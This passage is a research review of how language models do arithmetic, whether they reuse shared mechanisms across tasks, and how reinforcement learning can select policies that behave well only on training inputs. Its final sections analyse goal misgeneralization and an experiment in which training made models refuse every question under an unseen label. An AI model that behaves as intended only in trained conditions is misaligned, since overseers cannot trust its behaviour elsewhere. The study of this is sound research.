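Nikankin and colleagues studied sums written in digits. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked whether a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, adds the same way when the question is about dates or times. They gave it ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, such as which month comes six months after August.

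To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. The addition happens in layer 18. Earlier research had shown that language models represent the months in a circle, but at the position where the answer forms, a circle of months becomes visible only in layers 22 to 25, too late for the model to have added by moving halfway around it.

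The best evidence comes from copying model activity between ordinary sums and questions about months, in both directions. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, regardless of the original question. This worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. It also worked at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours. When they copied activity from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14 and never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but month questions with those sums produced different numbers after the activity was copied, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month.

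Feucht and colleagues then traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. The model uses 16 of them for months and 15 for weekdays. For hours, it uses 25 of them and one other neuron. When the researchers disabled all 28, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead disabled all the neurons in the layer except these 28, it fell only to 86%, and most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers. The other layers worked normally in both experiments, so the 28 neurons do not do arithmetic by themselves. But the model passes both tests for a single adder that an earlier section illustrated with pens and ducks.

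Llama-3.1-8B answers 82% of month questions correctly when adding no more than 12 months, compared with 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours within one cycle. Most of the errors occur when the answer passes the end of the cycle, as in two months after December. The model also makes mistakes with longer intervals, such as twenty months after October, although a swap intervention can reveal that it had reached the correct sum, 30. Across the month questions it answered wrongly, 63% of these interventions revealed a correct sum.

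The swap revealed the expected sum in a little over 60% of all questions about months, so the sum seems about as easy to recover from wrong answers as from right ones. Most of these errors therefore probably arise after the addition, when the model has to turn a sum such as 30 into June. Feucht and colleagues did not study how it does this. The model cannot do sums modulo 7, 12 or 24 when asked for them directly, so it may have no general rule for taking remainders and may convert sums to months in some more piecemeal way.

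### One adder with narrow parts

The 28 neurons fall into groups that each respond to the sum at a regular interval of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each group in effect computes the remainder when the sum is divided by its interval. The table shows what the groups would compute for four possible sums.

| Sum | Remainder for 2 | For 5 | For 10 | For 20 | For 50 | For 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
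| **14** | 0 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| **15** | 1 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **24** | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| **114** | 0 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The largest interval could in theory distinguish every sum below 100, but on a circle with 100 positions, 14 and 15 are almost in the same place. The smaller intervals separate them. One neuron responds to odd sums and another to even ones, and when Feucht and colleagues disabled only these two, the model put more weight on neighboring answers. The last row matches the first, which is consistent with the model sometimes producing 114 in the swaps when the expected answer was 14. Feucht and colleagues suspect that the model does not represent the hundreds because it never needs them for months and hours.

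Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that responds to sums ending in 4 a heuristic, while Feucht and colleagues would call it part of a base-10 adder. The two studies mostly address different questions. The first describes the parts that make up a single operation, and the second tests whether the same parts serve different kinds of question. Llama-3.1-8B does reuse the same parts, so in that sense it has a unified concept of addition, at least for the inputs tested. Its parts are narrow, but the concept isn't fragmented, because the groups of neurons work together on every sum instead of each handling different sums. Neurons that respond only to a range of results come closer to fragmented procedures. The periodic neurons should extend better to larger numbers, since the last digit of a sum follows the same rule at any size, but neither study tested this.

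A unity score based on the addition in layer 18 would be high for this model, even though the model gets twenty months after October wrong. To predict whole answers, researchers would have to measure every step between the question and the answer, including the conversion of the sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues also tested only addition, in one model and on three kinds of cycle. They did not test questions that count backward or ask how far apart two months are.

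### Similar representations with different functions

Other models represent numbers in similar ways. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared how eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families encode numbers at the input. All eight relied on the same 63 frequencies. Their encodings of a random sample of other words and word fragments did not match in this way.

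Similar periodic patterns in these models' number representations don't establish that the models all contain the same adder. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including simple word-vector methods that predate modern language models. Even a plain count of how often each number occurs in text has these periods. They then trained several types of network on the same text and used a probe to try to read the last digit of each number from its representation. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for a transformer and about 0 for an LSTM, an older type of network, although the LSTM's period-10 pattern was stronger.

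A simplified version of their proof explains how this can happen. Suppose a network encodes each two-digit number as

code = A × (last digit) + B × (first digit)

With A = 1 and B = 0.01, 47 becomes 7.04 and 38 becomes 8.03, so the last digit is easy to read. With A = 1 and B = 1, both numbers become 11 and can't be distinguished. The period-10 pattern is equally strong in both cases because its strength depends only on A.

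The training task determines whether the pattern becomes useful. Fu and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into blocks of up to three digits. Each block of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, apart from the carry, and the transformers learned to represent remainders in every run. When each number fit in a single block, the task didn't require remainders, and the results depended on the random seed and the training method. With one common method, the model eventually generalized to new sums for only one of the two seeds.

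A single model can also represent the same number differently in different tasks. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) studied how BERT, GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models represent the numbers from 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, order, arithmetic and other properties. The numbers kept nearly the same positions relative to one another, but each task placed them along mostly different directions in the model's internal activity. The study covered only nine numbers, and because it did not intervene in the models, it can't show whether the models use this shared arrangement.

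Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, did intervene, in Gemma4-12B, a newer model that handles both text and images. They tested addition and subtraction, such as 17 + 35 and 91 − 39, with each problem either typed or shown in a picture. For each of these four conditions, they found a small set of directions along which swapping the model's activity also swaps its answer. Within the same operation, using the text directions on images, or the reverse, recovered only 53.2% of the effect. A single rotation and rescaling raised this to 91.4%.

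A simple swap between text and images would therefore have made the two look partly separate, even though they share the same arrangement of numbers in different coordinates, so the swapping test can underestimate unity. But Juan and colleagues measured the result of the calculation in layer 43 of 48, close to the output, so their experiment shows that the results have a common form but doesn't show that the same neurons did the adding and subtracting.

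They also ruled out the possibility that the similarity only reflects the digit the model is about to write. Part of the activity they identified has no direct effect on the next digit but still encodes the whole number. In one test, they took the part that controls the next digit from a problem with the answer 52 and the rest from a problem with the answer 57. The model still wrote 5 first, and in 77.6% of such cases the most likely second digit came from the second problem's answer (here, 7). The model had evidently computed both digits before it wrote the first.

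Gemma4-12B seems to depend less on periodic patterns than Llama-3.1-8B does. Swapping only the directions that best matched such patterns recovered 23% of the effect of a full swap in Gemma4-12B and 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. The adder that Feucht and colleagues found may therefore be a poor description of how newer models add, even those that represent numbers in a similar way.

### Word problems

Questions about months make it obvious that the model should add. In a word problem, the model also has to decide what to calculate, or whether to calculate at all. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 213 studies of language models from the viewpoint of mathematics education. Most of the popular test sets consisted of standard problems, which a reader can solve by applying the obvious operations to the given numbers. The paper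 contrasts these with problems that require thought about the situation. For example, four 2.5-meter planks yield only eight one-meter planks, not ten, because a half-meter piece is left over from each. Another classic problem, how old a ship's captain is if the ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, has no answer. In a French study from 1980, 78% of first and second graders combined the numbers anyway, for instance by adding them to get 36.

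Strohmaier and colleagues gave 287 problems to five OpenAI models, five times each. One model, o3, solved all 213 standard problems every time. On classic problems that require thought about the situation, the share of acceptable answers rose from 51.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 80.0% for GPT-5. On problems that made no sense, o3 still calculated an answer 29% of the time without remarking on anything odd. The five models were released by August 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The researchers thought that training or prompting models to check whether a problem is realistic would very likely improve the results. In their own prompt, they said only that the task was to solve a mathematical word problem, which may have encouraged the models to calculate.

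The paper's title is a stronger claim than its test results support. Strohmaier and colleagues argue partly from how language models generate text. They write that a model given "three plus two is" doesn't calculate anything and has merely learned that "five" usually comes next. The experiments on Llama-3.1-8B count against this description, because the model computes a sum that appears in neither the question nor the answer and uses it to find a month.

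Their other explanation is that standard problems with a single numerical answer dominate the test sets, and few training examples reward a model for questioning the problem or declining to answer. "Work out what the question asks" and "combine the given numbers" lead to the same answers on nearly all such problems. A model that answers 36 to the question about the captain has added correctly but pursued the wrong goal, which looks more like goal misgeneralization than a failure of arithmetic. But the feedback may also be at fault, if training rewards numerical answers to problems that make no sense. Strohmaier and colleagues found nine such problems in a random sample of 100 from SVAMP, one of the most widely used test sets.

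## When learning one task helps another

Llama-3.1-8B uses the same neurons to add plain numbers and to count months. When tasks share a mechanism like this, training on one should improve the others. This effect is called task transfer, and researchers can test for it without first locating the mechanism in the network.

### Longer sums through related tasks

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits. Networks trained only on addition failed on longer numbers. When the same training run also included a related task with numbers of up to 32 digits, the more successful networks could add numbers much longer than 16 digits, often up to 32.

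One of the related tasks was subtraction. In another version, the researchers split addition into two tasks, one for the digit sums and one for the carries. The table shows this split for one of their examples, 56,405,028 + 55,928,732 = 112,333,760. The networks read and wrote all numbers backward, so column 1 holds the units.

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
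| **First number** | 8 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 5 | |
| **Second number** | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 5 | |
| **Digit sums, ignoring carries** | 0 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Carries received** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Answer** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In column 1, 8 + 2 makes 10, so the network writes 0 and carries 1 to column 2, where 2 + 3 plus the carry makes 6. A network that can do both partial tasks, digit sums and carries, with 32 digits has practiced everything that long addition requires except combining the two results. Training with only one of the partial tasks helped less, and the digit sums helped more than the carries.

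Networks may also divide addition this way on their own. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a one-layer transformer trained on five-digit addition appeared to use different attention heads for digit sums and for carries.

Longer inputs alone could not explain the transfer. When Cai and colleagues kept the format but replaced the related task with copying the first of two numbers, the networks did not extend addition to longer sums. Similarly, networks learned to copy longer strings of characters when they also practiced looking up characters in long strings, but not when they practiced reversing strings. In mazes, finding the shortest path and tracing a step-by-step search each helped the other.

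The networks may have transferred an ability to match up the digits of two numbers, and not a concept of addition, since keeping track of columns is a large part of what makes long sums difficult. The copying control does not rule this out, because subtraction and digit sums require that ability but copying the first number does not. A stricter control would have the network use both numbers without adding or subtracting them, for example by writing down the larger digit in each column.

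The transfer also had limits. Cai and colleagues trained each combination of tasks with five seeds, and only some of the networks extended to longer inputs. Even within one training run, accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits rose and fell sharply. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, so the networks had extended only to the lengths in the related task and had not learned a rule that works at any length. Transfer was strongest when the longer training length was no more than about twice the shorter. The researchers suggest that when the difference is larger, the network overfits to it. The network may then learn one procedure for short inputs and another for long ones.

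Training on two related tasks can also hurt performance. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, trained networks to copy ten symbols after a delay (full copying) and to copy only the even numbers among them (selective copying), varying the delay but keeping the total input length fixed. With rotary position encoding, a common way to give a transformer information about position, training on both tasks mostly made each task generalize worse to new delays, whereas Cai and colleagues had found that the same encoding improved transfer. Without position encoding, training on both tasks helped at delays moderately outside the training range and hurt at more distant ones. When the two tasks had widely separated training delays, selective copying helped full copying at long delays, but full copying got worse at the delays it had trained on. Two tasks that a person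 would consider closely related may therefore help each other, interfere, or help in only one direction.

Ordinary text may work as a related task too. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM-360M, a small language model, from versions saved at different points in its pre-training. Versions with more pre-training generalized to longer problems in both addition and mazes, even though the model could do almost no backward addition before fine-tuning. But pre-training gives a model many things, including experience with long inputs, so it is unclear from this result what carried over.

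### Shared parts and shared computation

To test whether the tasks came to share a mechanism, Cai and colleagues disabled each of a network's 36 attention heads in turn and recorded how much accuracy each task lost. Transfer tended to be better at the points in training when addition and the related task depended on the same heads. In arithmetic, the two tasks' attention patterns also became more alike as transfer improved, but this did not happen in the string tasks.

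This is a correlation, and it could partly be a product of the measurement. If a network already gets every long sum wrong, disabling heads can't lower its accuracy on long sums any further. So if the researchers disabled heads while testing long inputs, addition and subtraction would appear to rely on different heads whenever addition failed, even if both used the same ones. A more direct test would be to force the two tasks to use separate heads during training and check whether the transfer disappears.

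Heads are also large units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that two tasks can use different features inside the same head and still appear to share it. In Llama-3.2-3B, six tasks shared 17 components. Fourteen were whole blocks of neurons and three were heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific to each task.

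Better evidence that shared parts matter comes from 13 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave the models the same problems in digits and in words, such as "44 + 22" and "forty-four plus twenty-two." The median model answered 87.4% correctly in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. For each format, the researchers estimated which 1% of the models' internal units contributed most to the answers. They measured the overlap between two formats as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap with the digit format was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.005.

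Models with more overlap were also better at arithmetic written in English and Spanish words, though for Italian the link was not statistically significant. The pattern held for individual problems too. When a model hardly used its digit circuit on a problem in words, its answer was almost always wrong. It was more likely to be right when it did use the circuit, but still often failed. One possible reason is that a model has to read the number words before it can add. If it misreads them, the circuit gets no useful input, so low use of the circuit would result from the failure rather than cause it.

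De Varda and colleagues admit they have no theory of why or when the relationship should hold. Their method needs the new problems, though not the correct answers, so it can't forecast failures from training inputs alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty explained slightly more of the variation in correctness than their method did for English, and nearly four times as much for Spanish.

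Low overlap doesn't prove that two mechanisms are separate either. In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moves one or two steps forward or backward through months, weekdays, musical notes and four other cycles. For each cycle, they searched for a small set of neurons in one layer that preserved most of the model's performance. The median overlap between two such sets was only 0.122. They then disabled one task's neurons while the model worked on another task, and copied in the activity those neurons had during their own task. On a scale where 1 is full repair, activity from the same step, such as two forward, restored 0.651 more than activity from a different step.

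The neurons for one cycle can therefore perform a computation that another cycle can use. But Desai and Pendharkar counted only cases in which disabling the first task's neurons impaired the second task, so the second task already partly depended on those neurons. Their search may have found different small parts of one larger mechanism.

### Two languages for the same numbers

In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) built an experiment in which they could control what two tasks had in common. They adapted the small network that learned modular addition with 113 numbers and gave it two artificial languages, each with its own symbol for every number. No training problem mixed the two languages. They tested whether something the network later learned in one language would carry over to the other.

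Addition alone doesn't reveal which symbols correspond. Suppose someone doubles every number in a correct sum, so that 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14. The result is still correct, and the same is true of every sum modulo 113. The network uses separate internal codes for numbers in a question and numbers in an answer, so it can relabel them in different ways. The relabelings that keep all sums correct are

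number in a question: x → kx + d

number in an answer: x → kx + 2d

where k is any number from 1 to 112, d is any number from 0 to 112, and all arithmetic is modulo 113. This makes 12,656 possibilities, and no answer stays the same in all of them. With subtraction, the two d's cancel, so zero always stays zero. In plainer terms, any number minus itself gives zero, which identifies zero in both languages. Finding the larger of two numbers depends on their order, so adding this task leaves only one possible matching.

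The researchers trained 20 networks on each combination of tasks. They then trained each network, in one language only, to recognize whether the answer to a problem was 0, and separately whether it was 1. The table shows how accurately the networks recognized these answers in the other language, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Original training in both languages | Answers the tasks identify | Recognizing 0 | Recognizing 1 |
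|---|---|---|---|
| **Addition** | None | 49.4% | 49.2% |
| **Addition, taught as two separate tasks** | None | 49.0% | 54.5% |
| **Subtraction** | 0 | 85.2% | 48.8% |
| **Addition and subtraction** | 0 | 80.8% | 52.1% |
| **Addition and finding the larger number** | All | 77.8% | 77.2% |

The networks trained only on addition encoded answers in both languages along nearly the same few directions in their internal activity. Removing the directions identified in one language reduced accuracy in the other by 98.9 percentage points, while removing random directions had little effect. This ablation test suggests that the networks used one mechanism for both languages, but they used it with a different code for each. When the researchers read a result from one language with the other's output symbols, they got the right number only 1.1% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

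This is the clearest evidence here that shared computation is not enough for transfer. The shared activity also has to stand for the same thing in each task, and in this experiment the relations in the training data made that possible. Teaching addition twice added practice but no new relation, and it made little difference. In another test, the researchers used the same code for numbers in questions as in answers within each language. The networks could then no longer shift zero, and those trained only on addition usually matched zero across the languages.

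Riemenschneider and Frank changed what the networks learned from and saw the internal codes and the transfer change as predicted, which is stronger evidence than a correlation observed during training. But identifying every number did not guarantee a perfect match. The networks trained on addition and finding the larger number could read each other's language directly only 12.5% of the time, although corresponding numbers had similar codes. The researchers also kept only networks that had mastered all their tasks, which took 72 attempts for this combination. Natural languages also offer many other clues, such as shared words and translated passages.

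### Training on concepts

In these experiments, researchers chose tasks that would encourage a network to share what it had learned. Another approach is to teach the concept directly, as in the equal-sign lessons. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *CORE*, using a university algebra textbook. Like Mancoridis and colleagues, they had seen models state a concept and then misapply it. GPT-4o recited a theorem about the possible fractional solutions of an equation, but chose the wrong answer when a question swapped the numerator and denominator.

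They also report that Qwen2-Math-7B answered 74.3% of multiple-choice questions about the textbook's concepts correctly, but only 45.9% when it also had to answer three versions with reordered options correctly. They attribute this drop to shallow shortcuts. Some drop is inevitable, though, because getting four answers right is harder than getting one right. If the model's errors were independent, it would have gotten all four right for only about 30% of the questions.

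The researchers had a language model write 1,110 quiz questions from the textbook's 236 concept descriptions, then trained Qwen2-Math-7B on them in three ways. The first and simplest was ordinary reinforcement learning. In the second, whenever all of the model's attempts at a question failed, they showed it the concept description and replaced some of the failed attempts with new ones made using the description. In the third, they trained the model to make the same predictions without the description as with it. The model never saw the descriptions during testing.

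The table gives scores on 140 textbook exercises and three sets of other problems. The last two rows are controls, which the researchers did not test on the textbook exercises.

| Training | Textbook exercises | Chinese university entrance exam | OlympiadBench (competition problems) | TabMWP (word problems with tables) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 46.4% | 55.3% | 28.7% | 90.2% |
| **Quizzes** | 50.7% | 59.5% | 33.9% | 92.6% |
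| **Quizzes, replacing failed attempts** | 52.1% | 58.4% | 34.5% | 93.6% |
| **Quizzes, matching predictions** | 55.7% | 59.5% | 32.9% | 90.6% |
| **Random rewards** | | 55.8% | 29.9% | 89.6% |
| **Best four of six attempts** | | 54.5% | 32.1% | 88.3% |

Most of the improvement outside the textbook came from practicing on the quizzes. Adding the concept descriptions helped most on the textbook exercises, where the best result was only seven more correct answers than with the quizzes alone. Reinforcement learning accomplished little when the rewards were random and so gave no useful feedback. Selecting the best attempts improved results on the competition problems but slightly worsened them on the other two sets. Gao and colleagues used the same data in these comparisons, so the results can't tell us whether quizzes about concepts work better than an equal number of ordinary exercises.

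Another control tested whether the model was merely learning from a more capable one. A related model of the same size wrote the questions, and the researchers kept 670 that it could also answer. Training on these with the replacement method still raised the OlympiadBench score to 32.9%. The researchers also tried rewarding the model for applying the right concept, whether or not its answer was correct. On most of the problem sets, this helped less than replacing failed attempts.

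The replacement method had much smaller effects on three other models, which improved by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points on average and got worse on some problem sets. All of these models are small and older than the current generation. The researchers read the answers to 19 problems that both concept-based methods solved and at least one of the other two versions of the model missed. In ten cases, the answers from both concept-based methods used the right concept without guessing. The researchers did not look for a shared mechanism inside the model, so the gains could also come from better practice with many separate kinds of problem.

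### Teaching arithmetic as people learn it

In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) used GASING, an Indonesian classroom method that works from left to right. To add 47 and 38, a pupil first adds the tens digits, 4 and 3, to get 7. The units add up to 15, so the pupil writes 5 and raises the 7 to 8, which gives 85. The method suits a language model because the model also writes from left to right and can correct earlier digits in its written steps before giving a final answer.

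Researchers trained a model with 86 million parameters on 90,000 worked examples in Indonesian, covering addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It solved more than 80% of new problems. The model learned how the steps depend on each other before it could do the steps reliably. When it still got many small calculations wrong, blocking its access to a relevant earlier step already hurt its predictions more than blocking an irrelevant one. Overall accuracy then rose from below 10% to about 60% as those calculations improved.

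GASING's creator intended it to build intuitive understanding, but the model's training texts were worked procedures. The researchers did not train a comparison model on the same number of examples of the ordinary right-to-left method, so the experiment can't show that the teaching method caused the result. They also used only numbers of up to three digits in training and testing.

Qiu and colleagues compared several strategies more systematically. They started with a one-layer transformer that could not multiply two five-digit numbers and almost never got long division right. They then tried writing the answer backward, writing out the intermediate steps, and adding layers, which they compare to greater mental capacity.

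| Strategy | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| **Answer backward** | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **More layers** | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| **Written steps** | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| **More layers, answer backward** | 99.9% | 30.1% |
| **More layers, written steps** | 99.3% | 100% |

Writing digits in reverse order helps with multiplication because the calculation starts from the units digit, but it harms division, which starts from the largest digit. These gains can be explained simply, without conceptual knowledge. A network has a limited number of layers to work out each digit, so it does better when earlier digits or written steps contain part of the work. The test problems were also new examples of the same kinds used in training, so they could not reveal the weakness found in the equal-sign research, where children taught a procedure had trouble when problems changed form.

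### From skills to goals

All of these studies measure skill by counting right answers. With one partial exception, they didn't check whether a wrong answer would have been right for some other task. The exception is Riemenschneider and Frank's experiment, where nine of the 20 networks trained only on subtraction carried zero over correctly from one language to the other but not in the reverse direction. In the direction that failed, about 95% of the problems with the answer zero led to the same wrong number. This is a consistent mistranslation, though it concerns the meaning of a symbol rather than the network's goal.

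Training models on the reasons for good conduct is meant to influence their goals, but better arithmetic after a lesson on concepts is weak evidence that it will. A more direct test would adapt Cai and colleagues' design so that the main task leaves the goal ambiguous and a related task makes it clear. Researchers could train an agent on CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the end, along with another game where the coin's position varies, and then move the coin in CoinRun. If the agent went to the coin, and training with a control game without coins did not have the same effect, the goal would have carried over from the other game. An unintended goal could carry over in the same way. If the other game rewarded reaching the right-hand edge, a mechanism shared by both games would probably make the agent more likely to run past the coin.

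## Goals assembled from separate parts in reinforcement learning

An agent can have many skills without conflict, but if it has several goals, something has to determine which one it pursues in a given situation. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained by reinforcement learning to reach a range of target squares in mazes. They found that it pursued several goals, depending on the context. Eleven of its internal channels tracked the location of the goal, and they could partly steer the agent by changing the activity in those channels.

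So a network can acquire more than one goal without anyone planning it. It is hard to study how further training selects among these goals, because researchers rarely know which goals a network has. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* by building language models from parts they had chosen.

### A mixture of policies

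They describe such a model as a mixture:

π_w(y | x) = Σ w_i · π_i(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, and each π_i is a policy, meaning a complete way of behaving. In effect, the model picks policy π_i with probability w_i and responds as that policy would. The weights w_i add up to 1. The interesting components are conditional policies, which behave differently in different kinds of situation, for instance by solving one type of task and refusing another.

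If policy i earns an average reward of r_i on the training tasks, the whole mixture earns

R̄ = Σ w_i · r_i

Training could raise R̄ either by improving the policies or by shifting weight toward the ones that already score well. The mathematical model allows only the second. A policy that does well on the training tasks therefore gains weight regardless of what it does on any other task.

To keep the weights positive, Barzdukas and colleagues express each one through an unrestricted number η_i, with w_i proportional to e^(η_i). Adjusting these numbers in the direction that raises R̄ fastest gives

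dη_i/dt = w_i · (r_i − R̄)

A policy gains if it scores above the current average, and a policy that already has a large weight changes faster. The logarithm of the ratio between two weights is η_i − η_j. If both policies earn the highest reward, r*, this changes at the rate

d/dt ln(w_i / w_j) = w_i(r* − R̄) − w_j(r* − R̄) = (w_i − w_j)(r* − R̄)

The rate is positive whenever policy i has the larger weight and the mixture still makes some mistakes. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that policies scoring below r* eventually lose all their weight, and that among the best-scoring policies, the gap between the larger weight and the smaller one keeps growing.

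Suppose a mixture contains a unified policy that does what the trainers want on every task, a conditional policy that does so only on the training tasks, and a bad policy that fails on the training tasks. Their weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and their training rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.7, so the gap between the weights of the conditional and unified policies initially grows at a rate of (0.5 − 0.2)(1 − 0.7) = 0.09. The table shows how the weights change later in training under the same equations.

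| Average reward | Unified policy | Conditional policy | Bad policy | Conditional ÷ unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 4 |
| 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 7 |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.001 | 31 |

The unified policy never makes a mistake in training, yet it loses most of its weight. Each successive row takes longer to reach because the lead grows more slowly as mistakes become rare. Barzdukas and colleagues left open whether the smaller of two equally rewarded weights disappears completely, and in this example it does. The changes in the three η's always add up to zero, so as the bad policy's η falls without limit, another must rise without limit. It must be the conditional policy's η, because the difference between e^(−η) for the unified policy and for the conditional one is constant, which keeps the unified policy's η bounded.

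If the two starting weights were swapped, the unified policy would win in the same way. The reward here favors neither the unified policy nor the fragmented one, so the outcome depends on each policy's weight when reinforcement learning begins.

### Does training really amplify an early lead?

The growing lead depends on the training method. Barzdukas and colleagues note that under natural gradient ascent, which corrects for how the weights depend on the η's, the ratio between equally rewarded policies stays fixed.

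For a method in common use, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derived a similar law. GRPO, which many developers use to train language models, samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A correct answer that the model gives often appears in more samples and so receives more reinforcement. An answer with probability p appears at least once in K samples with probability

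1 − (1 − p)^K

With eight samples per group, an answer the model gives 1% of the time appears in only about 8% of groups, and the other groups don't reinforce it. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, the one that was most likely at the start ended up with nearly all the probability. When all three started equally likely, which one became dominant was random.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derived a more general version of the equation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* and called this collapse inevitable. That claim is too strong, because in their equation the ratios stop changing once every remaining outcome earns the same reward.

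There is good evidence that language models narrow in this way. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) used three reinforcement learning methods to train Qwen2.5-3B on five types of problem that have several correct solutions, such as coloring a graph. The model's correct solutions became less varied in 14 of the 15 combinations of problem type and method. Before training, it solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, it did so for as few as 22. The researchers largely prevented this by storing one example of each correct solution the model found and continuing to train on all of them equally. But this remedy would not stop a conditional policy from replacing a unified one, because the two give the same answers on the training tasks, and a program that sorts solutions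 by their content would count them as one.

The policies in a mixture can also come from ordinary training data. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models from scratch on mathematical texts that included worked solutions in several formats. Reinforcement learning quickly made the models use one format almost exclusively, usually the one that had been most accurate beforehand. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one format and 28% in a second, and reinforcement learning settled on the second. When the amount of the first format in the original training data was doubled, the initial shares hardly changed, but reinforcement learning now settled on the first format, even though the second was still more accurate at the start. The resulting model was also less accurate. The formats' initial shares and rewards were therefore not enough to predict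 which one reinforcement learning would favor, so a theory in which the policies themselves never change is evidently incomplete.

### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues' main experiment used Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small language model. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before multiple-choice questions and wrote responses for two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Each response begins with the character's name, which identifies the policy the model is following. After supervised fine-tuning on 1,500 examples, the model responded as Alice and Bob about equally often under either label.

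The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 480 questions, all with label A. They rewarded correct answers regardless of the name. The model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on the same questions under label B. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect. Three other models showed the same pattern.

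| Model | Trained label, before | Trained label, after | Other label, before | Other label, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 1B** | 40.0% | 63.0% | 40.4% | 0% |
| **Qwen2.5 1.5B** | 38.3% | 79.1% | 38.5% | 0% |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 31.4% | 65.0% | 34.5% | 0% |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 46.4% | 91.8% | 44.3% | 0% |

If Alice's share of the responses doubles, accuracy under label A should double too, but in Gemma 3 1B it didn't. The researchers attribute this to measuring accuracy by always taking the model's most probable response, which exaggerates small imbalances between the two characters. When they sampled responses at random in a preliminary test, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

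Before any of this training, Gemma 3 1B answered 65.1% of the questions correctly. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly restored an earlier ability, and a lack of knowledge can't explain the score of zero under label B. Training removed Bob because he earned no reward under label A, and he was the only character who answered under label B.

The researchers planted both fragments. They taught the model to refuse under one label or the other and included no character who answered under both, so reinforcement learning had no unified policy to select. The experiment shows that a correct reward can select a policy that behaves badly elsewhere. It provides no evidence that reinforcement learning creates such policies or favors them over unified ones. A follow-up experiment could add a third character, Carol, who answers under both labels. Carol and Alice would earn the same reward under label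 A, so according to the equation, whichever started with more weight would pull ahead. If Carol won even from a small starting share, something other than the reward must be favoring the unified policy.

The experiment also does not examine the network's internals. Alice and Bob probably use the same mechanism to work out the answer and differ only in when they give it. If so, the skill is unified and only the decision to use it is fragmented, so a unity score based on how the model answers questions would miss the problem.

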